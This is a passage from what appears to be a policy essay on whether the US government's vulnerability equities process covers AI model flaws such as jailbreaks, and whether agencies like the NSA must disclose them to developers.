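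It is less clear whether the process covers flaws in AI models themselves. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that somebody could exploit. A bug in the software that runs a model fits this definition. A jailbreak might fit too, but the charter excludes the misuse of a device's available features, and a jailbreak usually works through ordinary prompts. An executive order of June 2025 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI software flaws in their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities, but it did not mention the equities process. CAISI and UK AISI have reported the jailbreaks they found to American developers. No published rule clearly requires the NSA to do the same, and the agency would have an obvious reason to withhold a jailbreak for a model that a foreign government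 uses.
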